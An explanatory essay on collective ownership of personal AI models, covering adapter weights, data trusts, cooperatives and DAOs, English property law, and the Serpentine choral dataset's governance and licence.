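# Collective ownership of personal AI models and who controls them

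## Personal models, collective owners and the five powers of control

A personal AI model is an AI model, or an add-on to one, adapted to a single person's data, voice, documents or preferences. Companies hold most of these models, and the people whose data shaped them use them under terms of service. Under collective ownership, a trust, cooperative or similar body would hold the models on those people's behalf. The idea comes from older proposals for pooling personal data, as does its vocabulary of trustees, members and duties of loyalty. Owning models collectively has a difficulty that pooling data does not, because a personal model usually runs on top of a much larger model that belongs to somebody else.

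Suppose a woman lets a company tune an assistant on ten years of her messages so that it can draft her replies. It works well for some months, then starts accepting invitations she would refuse, writing sharply to her sister, and putting one friend's confidences into a letter to another. She can stop using it, but her other options depend on arrangements she has probably never had reason to look up. She may be able to have it retrained without some of the old messages, forbid it to send anything without her approval, move it to another company, or make this one destroy it. Or she may have none of these options, and it is not obvious that she would be better off if she and ten thousand others owned their assistants collectively.

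### What there is to own

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They determine what it does, and whoever holds them can run, copy and alter the model. A base model is the large general model on which someone builds a personal one, and it usually belongs to a company or a laboratory. Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. When the woman asks for a draft, the company's machines do inference by passing her request and whatever the company has stored about her through the weights.

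The company's stored data may contain no weights. Many assistants personalise their answers from a profile or "memory", which is a summary of the user's habits or an archive of past messages. At inference, the system looks up the relevant parts and gives them to the base model as text. This can work about as well as training does. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on Llama-2-7B, a small and now old base model. On a film-tagging task, looking up the user's history raised accuracy from 47.0% to 55.2%, and training a private add-on for each user raised it to 61.9%. On sorting news articles, the lookup did better, with 81.7% against 80.1% for the private add-on. A profile's subject can read it and, if the company lets her, delete the friend's confidences line by line. But the file contains only text, not a model of her, and the answers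 come from somebody else's model.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained on one person's or group's data, that changes a base model's behaviour. *Small Is Enough* (2026) describes one meant to restore a writer's own style to text that an AI has edited. It is trained on pairs of passages to turn a machine-styled version into the user's original. The system stores only the adapter's weights for each user. A person or a trust could hold these weights as a file, though nobody can read them like a profile.

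A company could also retrain every weight of a base model on one person's data. The result is as large as the base model and can run without any other model, so it is the closest thing to an object that someone could own outright, if the base model's licence permits.

Clones of a voice or a likeness can take any of these forms. Some voice systems train weights on hours of recordings. Others give a general model a few seconds of speech as input to imitate. If a singer's clone works in this second way, there may be no "voice model" for her to claim, just a short recording and a general model that would imitate anyone. Any legal claim she has over the imitation itself is separate from owning weights.

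### The size of an adapter and the model underneath it

Most adapters for language models use a technique that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers, x, by large matrices of weights. Call one such matrix W₀. Training leaves W₀ alone and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product makes a correction to it:

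h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model before training.

A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix adds 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the 16,777,216 in the matrix itself. A base model of about seven billion weights might have 128 such matrices worth adapting (four in each of 32 layers). At two bytes a number, adapters for all 128 would take about 34 MB per person, the size of a few photographs. Ten thousand members would need about 336 GB, which fits on one ordinary disk. Ten thousand full copies of the base model, at about 14 GB each, would take 140 terabytes.

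Storage is therefore no obstacle to collective ownership. Training is more demanding because each member's adapter needs its own run, which *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) gives as the reason the approach scales badly.

The larger obstacle is that an adapter cannot run without its base model. In a footnote to the LoRA paper, Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, would need about 354 GB of storage instead of 35 terabytes. They noted that 350 GB of this is the base model, which every version still needs in order to run. An adapter is a correction to one particular set of base weights, W₀, and does not work with a different set.

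Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* offered a toolkit that let app developers train adapters, of about 160 MB each, for the language model built into Apple's devices. They had to train a new adapter for each version of the model. A user asked in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, when the toolkit for the next operating system, OS 27, would appear. The user learned that Apple had stopped supporting adapters altogether, though developers still have the adapter files they trained.

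OpenAI is withdrawing in a different way. Its customers supply the training examples, and OpenAI keeps the tuned model on its own machines. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a running notice to developers, even active customers cannot start new tuning jobs from 6 January 2027, and models they have already tuned will run only until OpenAI retires the base model. Microsoft, by contrast, sells some of the same models through its own cloud and is still letting current customers train versions of gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini there, according to davevoutila (2026) in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* on the company's Foundry blog. The post also repeats an earlier promise to keep tuned models running after retirement. How long a tuned model stays available therefore depends on which company hosts it. A collective can avoid this dependence by building on an open-weight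 model, whose weights anyone may download subject to a licence. Nobody else can retire a copy on the collective's own disk, but the collective has to find and pay for machines to run it.

It is also unclear how much of a personal adapter is specific to its user. Sui and colleagues trained adapters for many users separately and then compared them. Thirty-two directions of change, learned from one group of users, accounted for between 54.1% and 67.9% of the change in the adapters of people outside the group, compared with 0.78% for the same number of random directions. Their design therefore keeps one shared bank of adapter parts, learned from many users' histories, and gives each new user eight numbers (16 bytes) that steer it. For 1,024 users this takes 151.2 MB, against 8.60 GB for private adapters, and it scored better on all twelve measures. These results come from benchmark tasks, most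 with about a hundred test users, and may not carry over to an assistant that handles someone's whole correspondence. If they do, they complicate ownership. A member leaving a cooperative that had trained such a bank on its members' histories could take her eight numbers, but they would be useless without the bank, which would keep whatever it had learned from her.

### Ownership as a bundle, and the five powers

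Property lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of rights that an owner can split up. A homeowner can let a tenant live in the house, give a bank the right to sell it if the mortgage goes unpaid, grant a neighbour a right of way across the garden, and still own it. Ownership of a personal model can be split up in the same way, so knowing who "owns" the model is of little use without knowing who holds each of five powers.

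1. The power to choose training data. A customer of OpenAI's tuning service selects every example the model learns from, and has no say in how long the result will run.

2. The power to change the weights. An engineer under contract to a cooperative might be able to alter any number in any member's adapter, while the members pick the data, write the rules and decide whether the models run at all. The engineer has no right to make changes that the members have not ordered. The members would still be wise to keep a log.

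3. The power to set rules of use. A laboratory that releases an open-weight model under a licence forbidding impersonation has made a rule for everyone who downloads it. If someone breaks the rule, the laboratory can sue, but it cannot reach into that person's computer and stop the model. Apple had a stronger version of this power over adapters, since developers needed its permission before they could put one into a published app, though not to train or test it.

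4. The power to run the model or switch it off. A cloud company that hosts a tuned model has this power in practice, whatever its contract says, without having chosen a single training example.

5. The power to take the model away or delete it. The developers whom Apple left behind can copy their adapters anywhere they like, or erase them. They cannot run them on the new system.

The woman with the faulty assistant would need different powers for different faults. To remove the friend's secrets from an adapter, she needs control of the training data and someone able and willing to retrain the weights. To stop the unwanted invitations, she needs a rule of use that lets the assistant draft messages but never send them. If neither works, she needs the power to switch the assistant off. Deletion is the hardest to be sure of, because someone can copy a 34 MB file without leaving a trace.

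In each case it matters both who is entitled to act and who is able to. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), which classifies how groups govern AI in common, treats granting or withholding access to weights as a governance tool on a par with written rules. That seems right for personal models too, because a collective without access to the weights depends on the goodwill of whoever has it, even if its bylaws are excellent.

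### Four kinds of collective holder

A trust separates control of a thing from the benefit of it. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021), English courts developed the idea to settle disputes over land between returning crusaders and the caretakers to whom they had handed their estates. In a data trust, people place their rights over data with a trustee, who decides how to use those rights within the purposes set by the trust's founding document. That document may require the trustee to consult them or may leave every decision to the trustee. In both cases the trustee owes them a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully in their interest. The Open Data Institute's *Data trusts in 2020* defines a data trust by this duty, as something that "provides independent, fiduciary stewardship of data". If a beneficiary complains,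 the trustee must prove that it acted loyally, and a court can intervene. A member leaves by moving her rights to another trust, so she can leave only if another trust exists. Data trusts still needed testing when the Ada Lovelace Institute described them, and whether a model's weights can be trust property at all is a further legal question.

A cooperative is an enterprise that its members own and govern, usually with one vote each regardless of how much they have contributed. A data cooperative pools or manages its members' data and decides collectively how others may use it. Members vote on policies or, more often, elect a board. *Data cooperative* (Fink, 2024) lists the board's duties as managing, care, loyalty and obedience to the law. Care means doing what is best for the cooperative, and loyalty means putting the cooperative first, so a member whose interests differ from the majority's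 may get less from such a board than from a trustee. She can leave, and in principle her data leaves with her. Fink holds that members should be able to revoke access at any time, but points out that this works only if the data never leaves the cooperative's control and outsiders who query it receive only the results. Members may also lose the cooperative altogether. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that the board of Mountain Equipment Co-op, a Canadian retailer, sold it to an American private-equity firm without the approval of its five million members. The Good Data, a British cooperative that sold its members' browsing data on their behalf, dissolved after it failed to attract enough members and Google refused to list its software in the Chrome web store. Google's refusal resembles what happened to Apple's adapter developers, since both groups relied on a platform controlled by a company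 that owed them nothing.

A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, governs shared assets by votes that its members record on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Votes usually count by tokens held, so a member who buys more tokens gets more say, the reverse of the cooperative rule. (Fink notes that some cooperatives also use blockchain tools, to get closer to direct democracy.) Duties are a DAO's weak point, because unless the founders have also set up a company or a foundation, it is often unclear who owes a token holder anything beyond what the software carries out automatically. A member can easily leave by selling her tokens, but the sale does not by itself return her adapter. A vote on a blockchain also cannot change weights on a server unless someone has connected the two or a person with access to the server chooses to carry out the decision.

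A contractual intermediary needs no special legal form. The parties sign agreements, and an independent steward grants access, checks what users do with the data and enforces the terms. The steward usually owes the parties little beyond what the contract provides. The Ada Lovelace Institute considers this form best suited to organisations that want to share data with one another, and doubts that it protects individuals well when harm builds up from many small uses, each harmless on its own and within the terms. An auditor would have to compare what people intended with the terms of the contract, and those terms with what the machines did. The contract also sets how much notice a member must give before leaving, what leaving costs, and whether anyone must delete her model when she leaves.

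Writers on data cooperatives disagree about whether "ownership" is the right word. Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher (2025), in *Data Cooperatives*, argue that a cooperative stewards its members' data but does not own it. They say ownership implies a right to exclude others, which suits neither a collaborative body nor a thing that many people can use at once without using it up. Fink writes more freely of data that users or workers own. Divya Siddarth, whose case for data cooperatives appears in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), questions the more basic assumption that data has a single owner, since every email involves at least two people. The woman's ten years of messages likewise involve her sister and her friends.

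The argument for stewardship is weaker for a personal model. The weights can be copied as easily as data, and many people can run the model at once without degrading it, but a person mainly wants the right to exclude others from using a model that writes in her voice. The choice between "steward" and "owner" starts to matter when she disagrees with the other members of the cooperative. If the cooperative is only the steward of her adapter, it should hand the adapter over or destroy it when she asks, whereas an owner could put her request to a vote.

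## Data trusts: the law and the pilots

A trust is an attractive way to hold something as personal as a model of how someone writes or sings, because the trustee has a duty of loyalty. *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), by the legal scholar Delacroix and the machine-learning researcher Lawrence, gives the fullest plan for such a trust. The plan was meant for data, as were nearly all later attempts to build one. It is less clear what a trustee would hold if the trust were for a model.

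### Pooling rights under a trustee

Delacroix and Lawrence start from the imbalance between people and the companies that collect their data. Each piece of data a person gives away reveals little, but a company can combine the pieces, and nobody has time to keep track of them all. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights to see their data, to move it and, in some circumstances, to have it erased. Few people use these rights. In one study that Delacroix and Lawrence cite, some large organisations reported never receiving a request for access, although the right was more than fifteen years old.

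Under their proposal, people who want similar things done with their data put their rights over it into a trust. Each member is usually both a settlor (someone who puts rights into the trust) and a beneficiary. The data can stay where it is, even on a member's own device. One trust might favour medical research, while another might try to earn its members as much money as possible.

An independent trustee then exercises the rights for all the members. A user would tell a website which trust she belongs to instead of accepting its terms, because the trustee would already have negotiated for her. The trustee has leverage because it can send the members' data to companies that respect the trust's terms and have it erased from companies that do not. Delacroix and Lawrence would like computers to answer requests to transfer or erase data within milliseconds, whereas the GDPR allows a month.

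A court can enforce the trustee's duties, which are stricter than the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. A trustee may charge for its work but may not profit from the trust or let its own interests conflict with the members'. Delacroix and Lawrence therefore reject a proposal by the American law professor Jack Balkin to turn technology companies into "information fiduciaries". They argue that a company cannot be loyal only to the people its data describes while it also has a duty to its shareholders to profit from that data.

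The last part of the plan is competition among many trusts. Trusts should be easy to found, and members who dislike theirs should be able to switch. Delacroix and Lawrence worry that only people who already think about their data would join. They consider a publicly funded default trust, modeled on default pensions, but are wary of its paternalism.

If the woman with the faulty assistant had joined such a trust, her trustee could stop the company from taking new messages and ask for a copy of the old ones. With ten thousand members, the trust might also win terms that the company would never offer her alone. But the adapter would stay the same, because no data right clearly obliges the company to retrain it. If she switched trusts, her rights would move, but the adapter would stay on the company's machines with the only base model it works with. Competition between trusts therefore puts much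 more pressure on trustees than on the company.

### What English law counts as property

A trust must hold property. In 2019 the Open Data Institute commissioned a legal report, which concluded that data cannot be property in the sense trust law requires in any legal system that has trusts. Delacroix and Lawrence quote and dispute this conclusion, but a good deal of English law supported it.

The Law Commission is the public body that recommends law reform in England and Wales. Its *Digital assets as personal property* (2024) explains that English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property. Things in possession are tangible, like a bag of gold. Things in action are claims that exist only because a court will enforce them, like a debt or a share in a company. In 1885 Lord Justice Fry declared that the law recognised no third kind.

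English courts have not treated information as property. In Oxford v Moss (1978), a case about an examination paper, the court held that confidential information was not "intangible property". In Your Response v Datateam (2014), a case about a database of subscribers, Lord Justice Floyd said that the law treats the disk that stores information, and any legal rights the information gives rise to, as property, but has never treated the information itself that way.

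This is sensible because a property right, unlike a contract, binds everyone and not only the people who agreed to it. That is tolerable for a watch, which only one person can wear at a time. But if facts were property, anyone who learned one might be interfering with its owner's rights. The Law Commission therefore asks whether a thing is "rivalrous", meaning that one person's use of it necessarily gets in the way of another's. A crypto-token is rivalrous because nobody can spend the same one twice. Digital files "as currently designed" are not, according to *Digital Assets*, the Law Commission's summary of its 2023 report.

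The UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* has been in force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since 2 December 2025. It has one operative section, under which a thing is "not prevented from being the object of personal property rights merely because" it belongs to neither traditional category. This removes Fry's rule and does little else. The section names no asset, although the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, describes the Act as explicitly recognising cryptocurrencies as capable of being property. An earlier draft used the words "capable of being", but according to Freshfields, another law firm, the Law Commission dropped them after people objected that they would make anything property. The Commission expects that "pure information" will never qualify and that most digital files will not, as Out-Law News reported in *Law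 Commission clarifies new digital asset property law intentions*. It leaves the remaining cases to the courts.

An adapter is a digital file, and if somebody copies it, its subject can still run her own copy exactly as before. It therefore fails the Commission's test, and the Act does not change that. Encrypting it would make no difference, because the Commission treats being able to keep others out as separate from being rivalrous. The Commission was writing about files in general, and a court could take a different view of weights, though it is hard to see on what ground. The phrase "as currently designed" leaves open the possibility that a different design would pass. A developer might build a model that runs only for whoever controls a particular token, and a trustee could hold the token, but whoever hosted the weights could still copy them.

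### Which rights a trustee could hold instead

Delacroix and Lawrence answer that trustees always hold rights, whatever the trust seems to contain. A trustee of land holds a right to the land. A trustee of a bank account holds a right to be paid by the bank, and the trust is valid without any physical money in it. In Don King Productions v Warren, the court even accepted a trust over contracts whose benefit the holder could not transfer. A wide range of rights can be held in trust, but some are too closely tied to one person. Delacroix and Lawrence give a licence to practise dentistry as an example.

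For a personal model this turns one question into several, and the answers differ.

Copyright is the most familiar case, since trustees commonly hold intellectual property. The woman owns the copyright in the messages she wrote, so she could assign it to a trustee, who would then license their use for training or refuse it. Her sister would keep the copyright in her own replies. Whether anyone has copyright in the weights is much less clear, because a training run produces them, not a person. The law of confidentiality may protect an adapter while it stays secret. Linklaters' *Digital Assets* lists confidentiality, intellectual property, privacy and data protection as ways to control what people do with information that is not property. The same list excludes media files from the new kind of property because they are not rivalrous, so a singer's recordings have no better claim to be property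 of that kind than her adapter does.

Contract rights look more promising. If the hosting company promises to retrain, run, hand over or delete the model on request, a trustee can hold that promise for the model's subject, much as it would hold a bank account. But the promise binds only the company, so it cannot be enforced against a thief who has a copy of the weights. If the company becomes insolvent, the subject may have a claim against the company but no claim to the file.

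Data rights were meant to be the core of the proposal, but they fit models least well. Delacroix and Lawrence acknowledged in 2019 that people could not yet delegate the GDPR's rights of access, portability and erasure to a trustee. They also accepted that people have less control over data the more it has been processed. A person has most control over data she supplied herself and less over data a service recorded about her, such as cookies. She has little more than a right to be told about the product of heavy processing, such as a credit score. An adapter is more like a credit score than like the messages it was trained on.

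### Clawing back a model

*In trust, data* (Porcaro, 2021) argues that US law can treat a particular database on a particular server as trust property, and proposes a stricter kind of data licence on that basis. The dataset's owner is both settlor and beneficiary, and the organisation that wants to use the data becomes the trustee. If the trustee trains a model that the trust's terms do not allow, the owner can claim the model.

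The remedy comes from ordinary trust law. If a trustee misuses $10,000 of trust money to buy land and sells the land for $15,000, the profit belongs to the beneficiary, who does not have to show harm. Porcaro would apply the same rule to models, software and statistical analyses. If an organisation has mixed the trust's data with other data, the owner could have it separated or the model retrained without it.

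The Structural Genomics Consortium already uses a similar arrangement for chemical reagents. Laboratories that receive the reagents become trustees and agree not to seek intellectual property rights over what they do with them. If a laboratory does create such rights, the consortium can claim them and open them to everyone. The consortium says the arrangement is useful partly because it sets a norm.

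Porcaro's trustee wants to exploit the thing it holds, a position Delacroix and Lawrence think no trustee should be in. The arrangement may still work, because the trustee only has to stay within a licence and someone else is watching. However, Porcaro describes gaps in it. A buyer who pays for the model in good faith, without knowing about the trust, may be able to keep it. The owner also has no recourse against someone who gets the same information elsewhere. For example, if a singer recovered one clone, another company might build a second from her concert recordings.

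Mixing is a worse problem for models than for money. The $15,000 can be traced to one piece of land, but in a shared bank of adapter parts trained on ten thousand people's histories, like the one Sui and colleagues built, no part is recognisably one member's. Removing one member's data would mean retraining the bank for everyone, and the trust would need a rule about who pays. In England, the claim would also have to start from something the law already protects, such as the copyright in a set of recordings, and a court would have to accept that the model is a product of it.

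One of Porcaro's more modest ideas may be more useful to people with personal models. The owner of a digital project places a copy of its data and code in trust, as a sort of living will, and the trustee must find a new steward if the owner closes the project or goes bankrupt. For adapters, the copy would have to include the base model or depend on one with open weights. Otherwise, the trustee could end up like Apple's adapter developers.

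### The pilots

"Data trust" had several meanings before anyone tried to set one up. A 2017 review for the British government used the term for standard terms and mechanisms that would help organisations share data for AI. The Open Data Institute's *What are bottom-up data institutions and how do they empower people?* notes that people in the field use the same term for different approaches. These differences matter when interpreting the pilots, because most did not attempt what Delacroix and Lawrence proposed.

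The Open Data Institute ran three government-funded data trust pilots in 2018 and 2019. One, with the Greater London Authority and the borough of Greenwich, covered data on electric-car parking and home heating. Another covered food waste data from manufacturers and retailers. The third, on the illegal wildlife trade, considered whether conservation groups should pool photographs and sound recordings that developers could use to train recognition software. All three were short studies of whether a trust would help, and none produced a working trust. The same programme also produced the legal report that denied data could be trust property and recommended contracts or a company instead.

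Delacroix and Lawrence later helped to lead the Data Trusts Initiative, which in 2021 described a data trust much as they had, as a way for individuals to pool the rights that existing legislation gives them. It funded three pilots, which dealt with patients' records at general practices, a study of children born in Scotland, and the residents of Brixham, a fishing town in Devon. These were closer to the original idea because they were meant to benefit the people whose data was at stake, but they consisted mainly of consultation and design. A trustee who wanted to go further would have met the obstacle identified in the 2019 paper, that members could not hand over the rights they were supposed to pool.

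A survey from the same year suggests that the difficulty was general. For *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021), the Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute questioned 45 people who ran data trusts or similar projects, or worked on related topics. Existing projects performed many of a data trust's functions, but performing all of them "remains a challenge". This admission is more persuasive than it would be from critics. The respondents were generally enthusiasts, and Lawrence co-led the wider project, according to the version published by GPAI, the Global Partnership on AI.

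The best-known attempt was in Toronto, where Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned a district full of sensors. When people objected on privacy grounds, it proposed a civic data trust, later renamed the Urban Data Trust, to approve and control the collection and use of data there. Critics feared that Google would influence the choice of board members, and in September 2019 Ontario's privacy commissioner called the trust "problematic". Sidewalk Labs gave up the trust that autumn in a new agreement with Waterfront Toronto, the public agency in charge of the site. In May 2020 it cancelled the whole project, citing the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. Even if the trust had gone ahead, it would hardly have been a bottom-up one, because the people recorded by the sensors would not have chosen their trustee.

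None of these seven projects appears to have held a model. The wildlife pilot came closest in subject, but its trust would have looked after the photographs, and the developers would have kept any models they trained. The pilots therefore give some evidence about how hard it is to set up a data trust, but almost none about whether a trustee can control a model. A later experiment with choirs at the Serpentine, a London gallery, went further.

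### Objections to trusts

Van der Sloot and Keymolen (2022), in *Can we trust trust-based data governance models?*, accept that an independent trust has fewer conflicts of interest than a technology company with fiduciary duties. They mainly fear that trusts will lead to more processing of personal data, since trusts exist partly to reassure people who would otherwise refuse to share it. Companies that want the data would then have a strong incentive to seek influence over a trust's board or pay for the marketing of trusts that suit them. They conclude that lawmakers should first ask whether data trusts are desirable at all, and that the answer may be no.

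For personal models the fear seems justified. A trust that paid for its machines by licensing members' voices would earn more the more it licensed. Delacroix and Lawrence can reply that a trustee who sold members short would be in breach of its duty and that a court could step in, but someone would have to notice the breach first. Van der Sloot and Keymolen suggest certification by another independent body, which would help, although members would then have to trust the certifier as well.

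The objection about scale applies only in part. A trustee cannot negotiate separate terms for every member, so it has to sort people into groups and accept that some will fit badly. But each adapter is made for one person, so a trust could easily let each member choose her own training data. Separate rules of use would be harder, because a hosting company will not want ten thousand different sets.

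They also point out that a store of many people's data attracts thieves. A disk holding ten thousand adapters, each able to imitate a real person, would attract them too. After a breach, the trust could not replace a member's voice the way a bank replaces a card number.

Van der Sloot and Keymolen think that, under the GDPR, a trust might have to obtain concrete consent each time a new party wants a member's data, because blanket consent may not be valid. They treat this as solvable, though it would return to members some of the work the trust was supposed to take off them. They also quote a warning that turning data into trained weights "ends up 'laundering' it", since nobody can then trace a decision back to its source. The suggested remedy is an agreement that records where data goes before any training starts, and a trustee is well placed to insist on one.

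The American legal scholar Salomé Viljoen makes a more basic objection. A company can use data about one person to draw conclusions about similar people, so sharing it can affect strangers. Porcaro, who draws on her work, gives the example of patients with a chronic illness who pool their data in a registry. Models built on that data may change how doctors treat everyone with the illness, or help employers screen them out. A trust cannot limit such effects to its beneficiaries, because they may also reach people who refused to join.

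Personal models raise the problem in two forms. First, different people's adapters have a good deal in common, as Sui and colleagues found, so members' adapters could help someone imitate people who never joined the trust. Second, the woman's trustee owes loyalty to her but not to the friend whose confidences are in the adapter, because the friend is outside the trust. If remembering those confidences makes the assistant more useful to her, loyalty alone gives the trustee no reason to remove them.

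Delacroix and Lawrence do not claim to solve this. They want trustees to check that members have the right to give the data they bring, and they expect legislation to set limits that apply to every trust. For genetic data they suggest a family trust, in which a parent contributes a genome for the benefit of the children. The same kind of trust could make the friend a beneficiary, and the trustee would then have to treat the two women impartially. This might work for a sister or a close friend, but not for everyone she has written to in ten years.

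Viljoen proposes that democratic public bodies should make such decisions for everyone affected. That suits a disease registry or a shared bank of adapter parts better than it suits one person's letter-drafting assistant. For the assistant, keeping the friend's messages out of the training data would be enough, if someone has a duty to do so.

### What a trustee could order

A trustee's power over a personal model depends on the rights and assets it holds. The table compares three cases. In the first, the trustee has only its members' data rights, assuming the law lets members delegate them. In the second, it also has a contract with the company that hosts the model. In the third, it runs its own copy of the model, built on an open-weight base model.

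| Power | Data rights only | Contract with the host | Own copy, open-weight base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose training data | Withhold new data and ask for erasure of old data | Approve the data before each training run | Choose all the data used in personalising |
| Change the weights | No | Demand retraining, if the contract provides for it | Have its own engineers retrain |
| Set rules of use | Only by bargaining with members' data | Enforce the rules the host accepted | Set them, within the base model's licence |
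| Run or switch off | No | Order a stop, but cannot keep the model running once the contract ends | Yes, while the money for machines lasts |
| Take away or delete | Move the data, but not the weights | Demand the file or its deletion, and audit the host if the contract allows | Yes, for the copies it knows about |

In each of these cases, the trustee could neither change what the base model learned before it was personalised nor recall a copy that had already leaked.

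The trustee might also have to refuse an order from the person the model represents. A settlor can make a trust irrevocable, which Porcaro counts as an advantage because it protects an asset if the settlor later changes her mind. That is reasonable for a public archive, but a singer who put her voice model into such a trust at twenty-five might want it destroyed at forty, and the trustee would have to check the founding document before agreeing. A trust for personal models should give each member the right to recall or delete her own.

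## The UK choral dataset and the Māori speech models

In 2024 fifteen choirs from across the UK sang for an AI training dataset. The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, who had already made Holly+, a model of Herndon's voice, wrote a songbook for the choirs and travelled to record each one. Researchers at IRCAM, a French music institute, and engineers at Stability AI worked with them to train choral models for *The Call*, an exhibition at the Serpentine from 4 October 2024 to 2 February 2025, according to Ocula's *Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst's Call and Response*.

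Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Dataset Card for UK Choral AI Dataset (uk-choral-ai)* describes 483 recordings totalling about 240 GB. Eight soloists with headset microphones stood in a circle inside the rest of the choir, while other microphones recorded the whole group. Each soloist therefore has separate tracks, which can identify the singer and which an engineer could delete. The other singers share tracks with the people around them, so removing one who changed their mind about taking part would mean discarding the whole take.

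### From a trustee to a steward

Serpentine (2024) first advertised for a "Data Trustee", an independent professional who would learn what the singers wanted and argue for it. The gallery planned to consult the choirs, then set up a framework for governing the data and run it "according to their wishes". By the time the consultation began, the role had become "data steward". Jennifer Ding held the post and was the choirs' main contact. She worked with Serpentine's curators and legal experts as a "trusted data intermediary", a body that holds data and deals with would-be users on the contributors' behalf.

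Ding was not the independent trustee that Delacroix and Lawrence had in mind. Serpentine, which hired her for the post, had also commissioned the exhibition, so it wanted the recordings to go ahead. Ding also co-led the experiment and is the first author of the main published account of it. None of this suggests that she served the singers badly.

The change of title also reflects the law. Serpentine's advertisement reserved the word "trustee" for someone who runs a data trust, but Serpentine set up a company that acts under contracts rather than a data trust, which makes the project a contractual intermediary. That is probably why Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025) puts "Trust" in quotation marks and refers to a trusted data intermediary in its subtitle. Given the doubts in English law about whether data can be trust property, the quotation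 marks are more accurate than the gallery's publicity, which told visitors that the choristers were part of a data trust experiment.

### The survey and the vote

Ding, Jäger and colleagues (2024) describe the consultation in *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice*. It began with open Zoom meetings, where Ding explained how developers would train models on the recordings and asked at which points the singers wanted more information or more say. Ding and colleagues write that a later survey drew over 100 responses from each of the fifteen choirs, which would make more than 1,500. But elsewhere they put the number of choristers in the hundreds, so "over 100" is probably the total for all fifteen choirs.

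Only 4% of the singers were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst making a choral model for the exhibition, but more than 25% were uncomfortable with anyone else training one. Over 92% were interested in credit for their choir, and 34% in credit for themselves. Many disliked the word "data" for their singing, and some called it "dehumanising", though others found the idea exciting.

Ding and colleagues conclude that a simple choice between opting in and opting out misses what people care about. The numbers support this, but singers were told in the survey's introduction that their recordings "will be used to train an AI model", so the decision to train the first model had already been made when they answered. The 4% may also be low because the singers had met the artists and agreed to sing for them, and anyone strongly opposed would probably not have taken part.

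The second part of the consultation dealt with licensing and used Polis, an online tool that lets people vote on short statements and groups those who vote alike. Thirty-seven people cast over 700 votes. One of the three resulting groups was fairly relaxed about wide reuse, and the other two opposed public sharing and commercial use. Even so, 90% of voters agreed to share the dataset with users who comply with its licence, and around 80% were interested in non-commercial sharing that credited the choirs and kept the same terms.

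Only thirty-seven people from the fifteen choirs voted, a small share of the singers and presumably the keener ones. The vote did cover the model that IRCAM and the artists had trained, as well as the dataset. But it was only advisory. Ding and colleagues planned to use the results in "future negotiations with the AI developers" over how to release both, and the developers were free to disagree.

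### A company and two agreements

Lawyers from two firms turned these preferences into a legal structure centred on the company that acts as intermediary. Ding and colleagues call this company Serpentine LLC, but the dataset card names SG Commerce Limited. English law has no company form called an LLC, so SG Commerce Limited is more likely to be the registered name.

The first agreement, the Performance Rights Agreement, is between the company and the singers. The singers did not write the songs, so they have no copyright in them, but performers have separate rights over recordings of their performances. The agreement pools those rights and sets out who may use the dataset and for what purposes, along with terms for security, credit and payment.

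A second document, the Data Rights Mandate, lets the soloists authorise the company to exercise their rights under the UK GDPR. Unlike the members of a data trust, each soloist keeps her rights, and the company acts as her agent. A company holding mandates from over a hundred soloists could put real pressure on a developer that mishandled the recordings. It could do less about a trained model, because the mandate cannot give the company a right the soloist lacks.

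### The dataset licence, clause by clause

Serpentine (2025) wrote a licence for anyone who wants to train on the recordings. It covers every model trained on them "in whole or in part", so including one choir's warm-up exercise in a large commercial training set would bring the resulting model under the licence. The table lists the licence's main terms and who could enforce them.

| Term | What the licensee must do | Who could enforce it |
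|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Use the recordings and models only for non-commercial art, education, research or private use, unless Serpentine permits more | Serpentine |
| Storage | Keep the recordings secure, in the UK or a country whose data protection the UK accepts | Serpentine, and the regulator if the same act breaks data protection law |
| Sharing | Pass the recordings on to nobody except permitted sub-licensees | Serpentine |
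| Soloists | Never extract a soloist's recordings or use them separately | Serpentine, and perhaps the soloist |
| Lawfulness | Use neither recordings nor models unlawfully | Serpentine, and anyone with a legal claim of their own |
| Code of conduct | Follow it when using recordings or models | Serpentine, once it supplies the code |
| Credit | Attribute the dataset in every public use of it | Serpentine |
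| Published models | Offer them to all recipients under a Creative Commons licence | Serpentine against the licensee, and the publisher against later users |
| End of the licence | Delete all copies of the recordings | Serpentine |

The choirs are missing from the right-hand column because they are not parties to the licence. English law lets an outsider enforce a contract term only if the contract provides for it or the term is meant to benefit a person or group the contract identifies. The licence mentions soloists but not choirs. A choir that found its singing in an advertisement would normally have to ask the intermediary to act, and rely on its own agreement if the intermediary refused.

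The code of conduct ought to be the strongest control on models because it covers how people use them as well as how they train them. But version 1.0 of the licence has only the placeholder "[URL]" where the code's web address should be, and the dataset card and Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Data Card* have similar placeholders. Unless Serpentine gave licensees the code some other way, a court could hardly punish them for breaking it. The missing address also affects the form of the credit, which the licence leaves to the code.

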